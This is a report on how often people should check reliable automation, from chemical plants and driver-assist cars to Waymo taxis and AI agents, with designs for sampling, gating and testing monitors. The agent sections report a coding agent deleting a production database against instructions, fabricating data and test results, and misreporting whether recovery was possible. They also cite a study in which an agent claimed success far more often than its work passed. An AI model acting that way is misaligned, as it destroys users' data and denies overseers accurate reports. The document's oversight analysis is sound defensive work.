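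Planted faults need not destroy the operator's trust, provided she learns immediately that a fault was not real. Bainbridge feared that deliberate computer failures would destroy that trust. In the chemical plant, engineers could add a few degrees to the temperature the operator sees, without touching the cooling valve. If they did this on one check in a hundred, she and her colleagues would see a planted fault about every two days. After each one, they would have to compare the thermometers again in case it was hiding a real fault, so the number of checks would rise by 1%.

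Planted faults could also justify fewer checks, because they measure how often people miss a fault. If the operator misses one jam in ten, her best schedule is three checks in each half-hour window. If she misses one in a hundred, the third check is no longer worth its $5, and if she misses fewer than about one in 190, neither is the second.

By the rule of three, she and her colleagues would need to catch about 570 planted faults in a row to show that they miss fewer than one in 190. At 175 planted faults a year, that would take more than three years, and the result would apply only to the kinds of fault that the engineers plant.

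The controller fails so rarely that, at this rate, there would be about 1,050 planted faults for each real failure. An operator might therefore start to assume that every fault is a test. She must treat each one as real until the software identifies it as a test, and the software must never identify a real fault as a test.

### Returning to manual control

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, had participants take over the gauges from the automation for part of a session and then hand them back. Participants took over either at a fixed time or only if they had been monitoring badly. Both versions improved their later monitoring of the automation.

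In *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000), Simon Farrell and Stephan Lewandowsky reproduced this benefit in a computer model made of simple linked units that learn from experience. The model also reproduced the basic complacency effect and the advantage of changeable automation. Ordinary learning could therefore account for complacency even if the operator is not overconfident or careless, though the model does not prove that people learn in the same way.

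For some equipment, manual control also serves as a check. If the plant operator moves the cooling valve by hand for ten minutes in each shift, she will find out whether it has jammed. This takes as long as five ordinary checks and replaces only one of them, so she still needs the half-hourly comparison. The main benefit is that she pays more attention to the other checks and keeps the skill she would need in an emergency. She might also make a mistake with the valve, so it is better to practise on a simulator if one is available.

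### Alarms

Only alarms, among these remedies, can greatly reduce how often a person has to check. If an alarm catches 90% of drifts, the failures left for the operator to find are a tenth as frequent, and by the square-root formula, her best interval between checks rises from 16 hours to 51.

An alarm for jams has a different effect because it doesn't change the detection window. She should keep checking every half hour until jams that the alarm would miss happen less than once in 10 million hours. If the valve jams once in 52,600 hours, the alarm has to catch about 99.5% of jams before she can stop. If the valve jams in only one of every twenty controller failures, catching 90% of jams is enough.

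Onnasch and colleagues tested how people adapt to alarms that miss events. They divided 65 students into five groups, one without an alarm and four with alarms that caught between 68.75% and 93.75% of gauge malfunctions. At every level of reliability, students and alarms together did better at the gauges than students alone, and the most reliable alarm gave the best result. But students with the least reliable alarm put more effort into watching the gauges and did worse on one of their other tasks.

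This agrees with a 2007 analysis of 22 studies by Wickens and Stephen Dixon. When a system was more reliable, people tended to overlook more of the events it missed, but they and the system together still caught more events. A more reliable alarm can therefore make a plant safer even if it makes the operator less watchful. When reliability was below about 70%, people did worse with the system than with no automation.

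Designers can make an alarm more sensitive, but it will then raise more false alarms. Suppose an alarm checks the controller once an hour, catches 90% of failures and gives a false alarm in 1.7% of the hours when nothing is wrong. With one failure in 52,600 hours, it would sound about every two and a half days, and about one alarm in a thousand would signal a real failure. People respond slowly to alarms that are usually false, and some stop responding altogether.

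A less sensitive alarm also has a drawback, because it misses more faults. In another experiment with 65 students, one alarm caught 92% of gauge faults but was right only 35% of the time, and another caught 60% but was right 88% of the time. The students responded about a second faster when the second alarm sounded. They lost that advantage on the faults it missed, so the average time to correct a fault was about four seconds with either alarm, compared with 5.4 seconds without one.

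An alarm can also fail without anyone noticing, so it needs checking too. Suppose it fails silently once every ten years on average. With a monthly test, it would be out of action about 0.4% of the time. That just meets the requirement to catch 99.5% of jams, provided the alarm detects practically every jam when it is working. One test a month could then replace about 1,460 half-hourly checks, as long as the alarm has its own temperature sensor.

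## Supervising cars and AI agents as they become more reliable

The jobs of self-driving cars and AI agents change over time, whereas the plant operator's controller does the same job year after year. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to plan a task and carry it out with tools such as a web browser or a database. Developers keep changing the software in both cars and agents, mostly to make it fail less often, and people then trust it with more.

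### What rising reliability changes

Suppose an agent that pays a firm's smaller suppliers fails once in 1,000 hours. An undetected failure costs $100 an hour and a check costs $5, so the square-root formula gives a best interval of 10 hours between checks. A new version fails a hundred times less often, which lengthens the interval to 100 hours. The firm then puts the agent in charge of all its payments, where an undetected failure costs $10,000 an hour, and the best interval is 10 hours again.

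Under that formula, greater reliability justifies less checking only if the failure rate falls by a larger factor than the possible loss grows. A system can also become more reliable per action but less reliable per hour. An agent that makes half as many mistakes per action but works ten times as fast makes five times as many mistakes per hour.

| Change | Best interval if losses grow with delay | Best interval if a fault has a fixed detection window |
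|---|---|---|
| Failures become rarer | Longer | The same, until checks are no longer worth making |
| People entrust more to the system | Shorter | The same, but checks are worth making at lower failure rates |
| Faults do harm sooner | Shorter | Shorter, until no check can come in time |
| Each check takes longer | Longer | The same or shorter, but checks are worth making only at higher failure rates |
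| Supervisors lose practice | Slightly shorter, because checks miss more | Shorter, because the response is slower |

Only the first change and the cost of each check favour less checking. The others can cancel much of the benefit.

### Drivers of partly automated cars

Many new cars can steer, accelerate and brake themselves but require the driver to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. This is Level 2 on the standard scale of driving automation. The detection window is very short. Suppose a car is travelling at 70 miles per hour (31 metres per second) and the automation does not react to a lorry stopped 150 metres ahead. The car needs about 70 metres to stop under hard braking, so the brakes must come on within the first 80 metres, or about 2.6 seconds. If the driver needs 1.5 seconds to recognise the danger and reach the pedal, the detection window is 1.1 seconds.

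The time-to-harm rule requires the driver to look at the road about once a second, which amounts to watching it all the time. A driver who looked up every ten seconds would catch about 11% of such failures.

Continuous watching takes up the driver's time, and a driver who has to watch might as well drive. If the driver's time is worth $18 an hour and a crash costs $1 million, watching is worthwhile as long as the car fails in this way more than once in about 56,000 hours. Someone who drives an hour a day would take 150 years to cover that many hours. By the rule of three, they would need about 450 years without a failure to rule out a higher failure rate, so no driver can learn from experience that it is safe to stop watching.

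But people are poor at this kind of watching, as the laboratory studies of missed failures suggest. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, warns in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the monotony of supervising Level 2 systems can wear down drivers' attention, and that many drivers trust the technology too much.

Carmakers therefore also have the car monitor the driver. *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?* (Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues, 2019) compared seven systems on sale around 2017. Most measured attention by the driver's use of the steering wheel or the car's position in its lane. Only Cadillac's used a camera facing the driver, and Infiniti's appeared to have no response to an inattentive driver.

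Tesla's warning sequence had the most stages. It began with a written message to hold the wheel, and a border on the display started to pulse two seconds later. The first beeps came 15 seconds after the message. After 30 seconds, the system announced that automatic steering was unavailable for the rest of the drive and began to slow the car. After 37 seconds, it switched on the hazard lights. At 70 miles per hour, the car would travel about 470 metres between the message and the first beep.

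Limits like these can reduce the time a driver spends looking away, but they cannot protect the driver from a failure during that time. If a driver looks away for 2 seconds in every 10 and has a window of 1.1 seconds to correct a failure, the driver will be too late for any failure in the first 0.9 seconds of a glance, which is 9% of failures. If the system allows the driver to look away for 15 seconds in every 30, the figure is 46%. A hand on the wheel is also weak evidence of attention, much like a log entry on the *Royal Majesty*. A camera that tracks the eyes provides better evidence, although people can look at the road without noticing what is on it.

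Cabrall and colleagues also sorted the remedies that automation researchers had recommended. In about 70% or more of the studies, researchers recommended supporting the supervisor's understanding or making better use of information from the surroundings. In about half, they suggested shortening the supervised periods or using training and rewards. In fewer than about 5%, they recommended avoiding the supervising role altogether.

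### How driverless taxis replace the watching driver

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, took that last option. Its taxis have nobody at the wheel, and nobody continuously watches them remotely. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), remote staff respond when a car's software requests information, and the software can reject their advice. In February 2026, about 70 of these staff were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. If they had watched the cars instead, each person would have been responsible for about 43, and checking each car for ten seconds would have taken about seven minutes.

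Remote staff could not respond to an emergency within one second. A message takes a median of 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and a centre in the United States, or 250 milliseconds for centres abroad, so the round trip takes 300 to 500 milliseconds before anyone has thought about the problem. The car therefore has to handle emergencies itself. The companies say their cars are often designed to stop somewhere safe, typically at the side of the road, if they cannot reach remote staff in time.

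This arrangement relies on the software to detect when it needs help. A car can request help with a lane it recognises as blocked, but it won't do so if it mistakes a closed lane for an open one. The remote staff can also be wrong. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, describes a Waymo that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote worker gave the car incorrect information. Waymo and six other companies refused to tell the senator how often their staff intervene, so outsiders cannot determine how much of a fleet's safety record depends on the software alone.

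Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. That works out to about three of the most serious crashes, compared with 58 for human drivers. With so few events, the true rate of these crashes could plausibly be anywhere from one in 31 million miles to one in 440 million, but even the highest of these rates is well below the human rate of about one in 5 million.

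An independent study by IIHS researchers also found that driverless Waymo cars crashed less often than human drivers, with 68% fewer crashes per mile over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. The study counted only crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. The institute's president judged the federal reporting system too weak for continuous monitoring of a large expansion. One reason is that companies must report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo volunteers its mileage.

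### The freeway pause of November 2026

Waymo began offering freeway trips in California in November 2025. In May 2026, after incidents around construction zones, it paused them nationwide, made corrections, and gradually resumed them from late July. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. In San Francisco, another tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo again paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company was still providing more than half a million rides a week on surface streets.

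Waymo's crash statistics could not have given much warning of this, because their human benchmark leaves out freeways and the company says the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries. If only a crash counts as a failure, Waymo's record in construction zones may still have shown no failures when the state intervened. Somebody found these incidents before they did harm, which is the purpose of a check. Such incidents are also more common than crashes, so they provide evidence sooner.

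A fleet differs from a single machine because every car with the same software shares its faults, so three could make the same mistake at one closure. A rare fault will appear much sooner among 3,000 cars than in one car, but by then all of them already have it.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, so the miles in its record may come from a different system than the one now on the road. By the rule of three, a new version with no earlier evidence would have to drive about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash to show that it is no worse than human drivers at avoiding them. Waymo's fleet was driving over four million miles a week in February 2026, so this would take about three and a half weeks. Showing that the new version matches the fleet's own rate, about one such crash in 90 million miles, would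 take more than 15 months. A company that updates its software more often than that has to argue that evidence from earlier versions still applies.

Expansion weakens the record in the same way. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars keep meeting new and unexpected situations as the company deploys them in a growing number of American cities, now 15. On freeways, Waymo went back to supervising its cars, continuing to test them with specialists behind the wheel. This is sensible where the record is weak, provided that the specialists work in short enough spells to stay attentive.

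### AI agents have already failed

AI agents as a class have already failed, so only a particular deployment, meaning one version of an agent with a certain set of tasks and permissions, may have run without a known failure. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database, although its user had repeatedly told it to restrict its changes. It had earlier fabricated data and test results, and after the deletion it wrongly reported that recovery was impossible.

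The owner of such a deployment should take the failures of other agents into account. The plant operator could perhaps justify a 50% prior probability that a simple control program was perfect, but nobody could justify that for an agent built on a language model. The agent's clean record is therefore at best evidence that it rarely fails, not that it never will.

An agent that succeeds in 97% of attempts might fail every time on 3% of tasks, in which case one careful review of each kind of task would expose the problem. Or it might fail on 3% of attempts at any task, in which case it has only an 86% chance of getting the same task right five times in a row, and one success doesn't guarantee the next. An agent's own report of success also doesn't verify that its work is correct. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes trials of four models on 50 tasks in which one model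 submitted work every time, but an external test accepted only 44% of it.

How much time a reviewer has to catch a fault before it shows depends on the failure. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced 95 failed runs. The median fault entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and its visible symptom was 67% of the run. In a ten-hour run with those proportions, the fault would enter after 1.8 hours and show 6.7 hours later, so a single check halfway through would come after the fault but before the symptom.

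In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. In one run, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for a file location. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited 81 turns for a reply. A person reading the log at any point during the wait could have seen the mistake. Wang and colleagues used an AI model to annotate the runs. They studied only failures, so their figures describe how failures develop, not how common they are.

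A deleted database is different because the harm is complete within seconds. Restoring the agent's own pre-fault state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs.

### Approving every action, reviewing samples and gating

A person can supervise an agent by approving each action before it happens. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, one in 10,000 is seriously wrong, and each approval takes 20 seconds. The reviewer spends five and a half hours a day on approvals and sees a bad action about once in ten working days. If the reviewer misses 30% of bad actions, as people did with targets when one picture in a hundred contained one, catching one takes about 79 hours of work. At $50 an hour, that is nearly $4,000, which may be worth paying if the agent handles large payments but not if it tidies documents. The reviewer would probably miss more than 30%, because bad actions are a hundred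 times rarer than those targets.

Reviewing a random sample is cheaper but serves another purpose. If a fraction q of actions is faulty, the chance that n random reviews include no faulty action is (1 − q)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q) ≈ 3 / q

| Fraction of faulty actions | Reviews needed for a 95% chance of finding one | Time at 20 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 1.7 hours |
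| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 17 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 166 hours |

This applies the rule of three to actions instead of hours, and it assumes that the reviewer recognises every fault. A reviewer who misses 30% of faults needs about 43,000 reviews for the last row instead of 30,000. At 1,000 actions a day, even 30,000 reviews would mean checking everything the agent did for a month.

Reviewing a sample of an agent's actions doesn't prevent much harm, since someone who reviews 1% of actions catches 1% of the faults. Its main use is to estimate how often the agent goes wrong, which it can do efficiently, especially if many users of the same agent pool their results. The reviewer has to choose actions at random and check each one carefully, because a thousand quick approvals provide little evidence about the error rate.

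Reviewers can use an automatic monitor to pick out the actions most likely to be faulty. Suppose one action in 10,000 is faulty, and the monitor flags 2% of all actions, including 80% of the faulty ones. One in 250 flagged actions is then faulty, so reviewing 750 of them gives a 95% chance of finding a fault. Reviewers never see the other 20% of faulty actions unless they also sample some unflagged ones.

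The third method, a gate, holds back certain actions until a reviewer approves them. If five of the agent's 1,000 daily actions are irreversible, such as deleting data or sending money abroad, the reviewer can spend five minutes on each and finish in 25 minutes. A gate also solves the problem of the short detection window. The deletion takes only a second, but it cannot start until the review is finished, so the reviewer has as much time as the review needs.

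A gate works only if the agent cannot get past it. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the action remains possible, from an effective gate, which makes a rejected action impossible to carry out. Replit's user had given instructions, but the agent could still delete the database. In another of Jarmak's examples, the same failure could affect both a database and its recovery data, and no warning in a prompt would have changed that. Separate permissions and a backup that the agent cannot change or delete would limit the loss even if a reviewer approved the wrong action.

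Checks on minor actions can be relaxed gradually as evidence accumulates. Jarmak recommends extending an agent's authority one step at a time within a defined class of action, without using evidence from one class to justify authority in another. Ten thousand good edits to test files, for example, are very little evidence about whether an agent should be allowed to delete customer records.

### Checking more after an incident

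Most of the calculations for the plant assumed a constant failure rate, but an agent's mistakes may come in clusters. One that misreads a test result may edit the wrong file, and the result of that edit then misleads it further. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, represent this with a Hawkes process, in which every incident temporarily raises the rate of further incidents:

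rate now = μ + the sum of φ(time since incident) over all past incidents

Here μ is the rate without any recent incidents, and φ is the extra rate that one incident adds, which fades with time. If an incident raises the rate a hundredfold, then under the square-root formula, checks should be ten times as frequent immediately afterwards and become less frequent as the effect fades.

There is some evidence that incidents cluster in real agents' work. In records of coding agents from five software projects, a model with a memory of incidents predicted the timing of 52 later incidents better than one without. Together, their timings were about 23,000 times as probable under the model with memory, a factor of only about 1.2 per incident. A second set of 950 runs also favoured the model with memory. Yan and colleagues call these analyses exploratory, and their labels for the incidents are provisional.

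They then simulated a project that either a person or an AI system controls. The person costs more but can put effort into checking, which weakens φ and leaves μ unchanged. A program learned by trial and error how much to check and how readily to hand over control in either direction. The scores below combine the quality of the work with penalties for risk, supervision and handovers, and higher is better.

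| Policy | Score if the AI starts in control | Score if the person starts in control |
|---|---|---|
| Near-ideal policy with full information | −93.3 | −94.2 |
| Learned policy with memory of when incidents happened | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Learned policy without that memory | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| AI in control throughout | −98.1 | – |
| Person in control throughout | – | −96.0 |

Switching control between the person and the AI was better than leaving either in charge throughout, provided the policy took account of when incidents had happened. A policy that ignored this timing and started with the person did worse than leaving the person in control. The best division of work depended heavily on the assumptions. When the AI started in control, the person was in charge for 46% of the time in the standard case, 0.9% when incidents triggered others half as strongly, and 74% when they did so one and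 a half times as strongly. Raising the person's fixed cost from 75% to 125% of the standard figure cut the person's share of the time from 76% to 14%.

The model assumes that the supervisor sees every incident promptly, which is a serious limitation for a system that has never failed. When no incidents have been recorded, a supervisor following the learned policy would tend to check less and let the AI work alone, even if a hidden failure had already happened. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that delays in detection may make sustained supervision more valuable. Their approach is therefore a good guide to how much to increase checking after a known incident, but someone still has to make enough routine checks to discover the first one.

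### Losing the skill to check

People who stop checking may also forget how. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organisation whose staff look for errors with the help of an automatic checker that sometimes becomes unavailable. They use signal detection theory, in which a number called d′ measures how well an observer can tell faulty work from good work. Independent sources of evidence add up as squares:

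d′² = what untrained people can see + trained human skill + the automatic checker

If staff wrongly reject 5% of good work, the chance of detecting an error is Φ(d′ − 1.645), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Skill fades from one period to the next unless practice or training replaces it, and both cost money. The organisation chooses how much practice and training to pay for. It knows that skill fades, and it bears the full cost of every missed error.

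A better checker makes skill less valuable while the checker is working, so the organisation keeps less skill. The simulated results after a long spell without interruptions are below.

| Automatic checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors detected with the checker | Errors detected when it first fails | Errors detected ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
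| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organisation in the last row has minimised its expected cost, so it is not complacent in Moray's sense. Over a long history that includes interruptions, it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the organisation with the weakest checker. It does worse only during interruptions, when it misses 41.3% compared with 23.0%. Whether this is acceptable depends on what an error could do. The average matters if errors only spoil product, but if one missed error could be a disaster, an organisation needs a minimum level of skill for when the checker fails.

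In the model, requiring staff to detect at least 50% of errors during any interruption would raise the last organisation's costs by about 15%. Staff can also become more suspicious once the checker has failed. If they accept false alarms on 20% of good work instead of 5%, the share of errors they detect at the start of an interruption rises from 21.5% to 50.6%.

Retraining staff after the checker fails comes too late for the first decisions. Suppose staff lose 10% of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to have any effect. They must make four rounds of decisions with the skill they already have, and that skill declines three times before the last round. To still have the required level in that round, they must start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.37, times as much.

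These results come from a model, and the real-world evidence is less direct. Gan and Gan cite a 2025 study of colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel for growths that may become cancerous. After clinics introduced AI assistance, doctors working without it found such growths in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4%. The study was observational, so differences between patients or in doctors' effort could explain part of the fall.

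Some regulators already require practice. An American reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter to keep an active licence, and airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. Gan and Gan suggest similar rules for people who check AI systems' work: a minimum amount of unaided checking, regular tests on cases with known errors, and supervised work for anyone who falls below the minimum. They would base the minimum on the detection rate the organisation needs rather than on hours.

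### Checking the automatic monitor

An automatic monitor that reviews an agent's actions is itself a reliable system that almost never appears to fail. If it stops working, it raises no alarms, just as it raises none when the agent behaves well. Jarmak separates two questions about any such monitor: whether it ran on the work at all, and whether it can tell good work from bad. The first is easy to overlook. For example, Gan and Gan point out that software can compile normally even though a security scanner has failed to analyse it.

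A planted fault shows with little effort whether a monitor is still working, as a regular test does for an alarm. If a monitor silently stops working once a year on average, a test program that submits a known bad action every hour keeps the monitor's downtime below 0.01%. The bad action must be harmless, and the program must send it through the same route as real actions.

The second question is harder. By the rule of three, a monitor that catches 300 planted faults in a row probably misses fewer than 1% of faults of that kind. But testers can't plant kinds of faults they haven't thought of, and finding one in ordinary work takes many reviews. In the earlier example, where the monitor flagged 80% of the faults, only one unflagged action in 49,000 was faulty, so a reviewer would have to read about 147,000 unflagged actions for a 95% chance of finding a fault. A monitor built on the same model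 as the agent, or relying on the same incorrect documents, may also miss the faults that the agent makes, as happened with the *Royal Majesty*'s position alarm.

The test program may also fail, and so could any program added to test it. A better design treats a missing alarm as a fault. If every planted action should trigger an alarm within the hour, and one doesn't, either the monitor or the test program has stopped working. The gate can then close automatically, preventing the agent from making irreversible changes until someone finds out which one failed.
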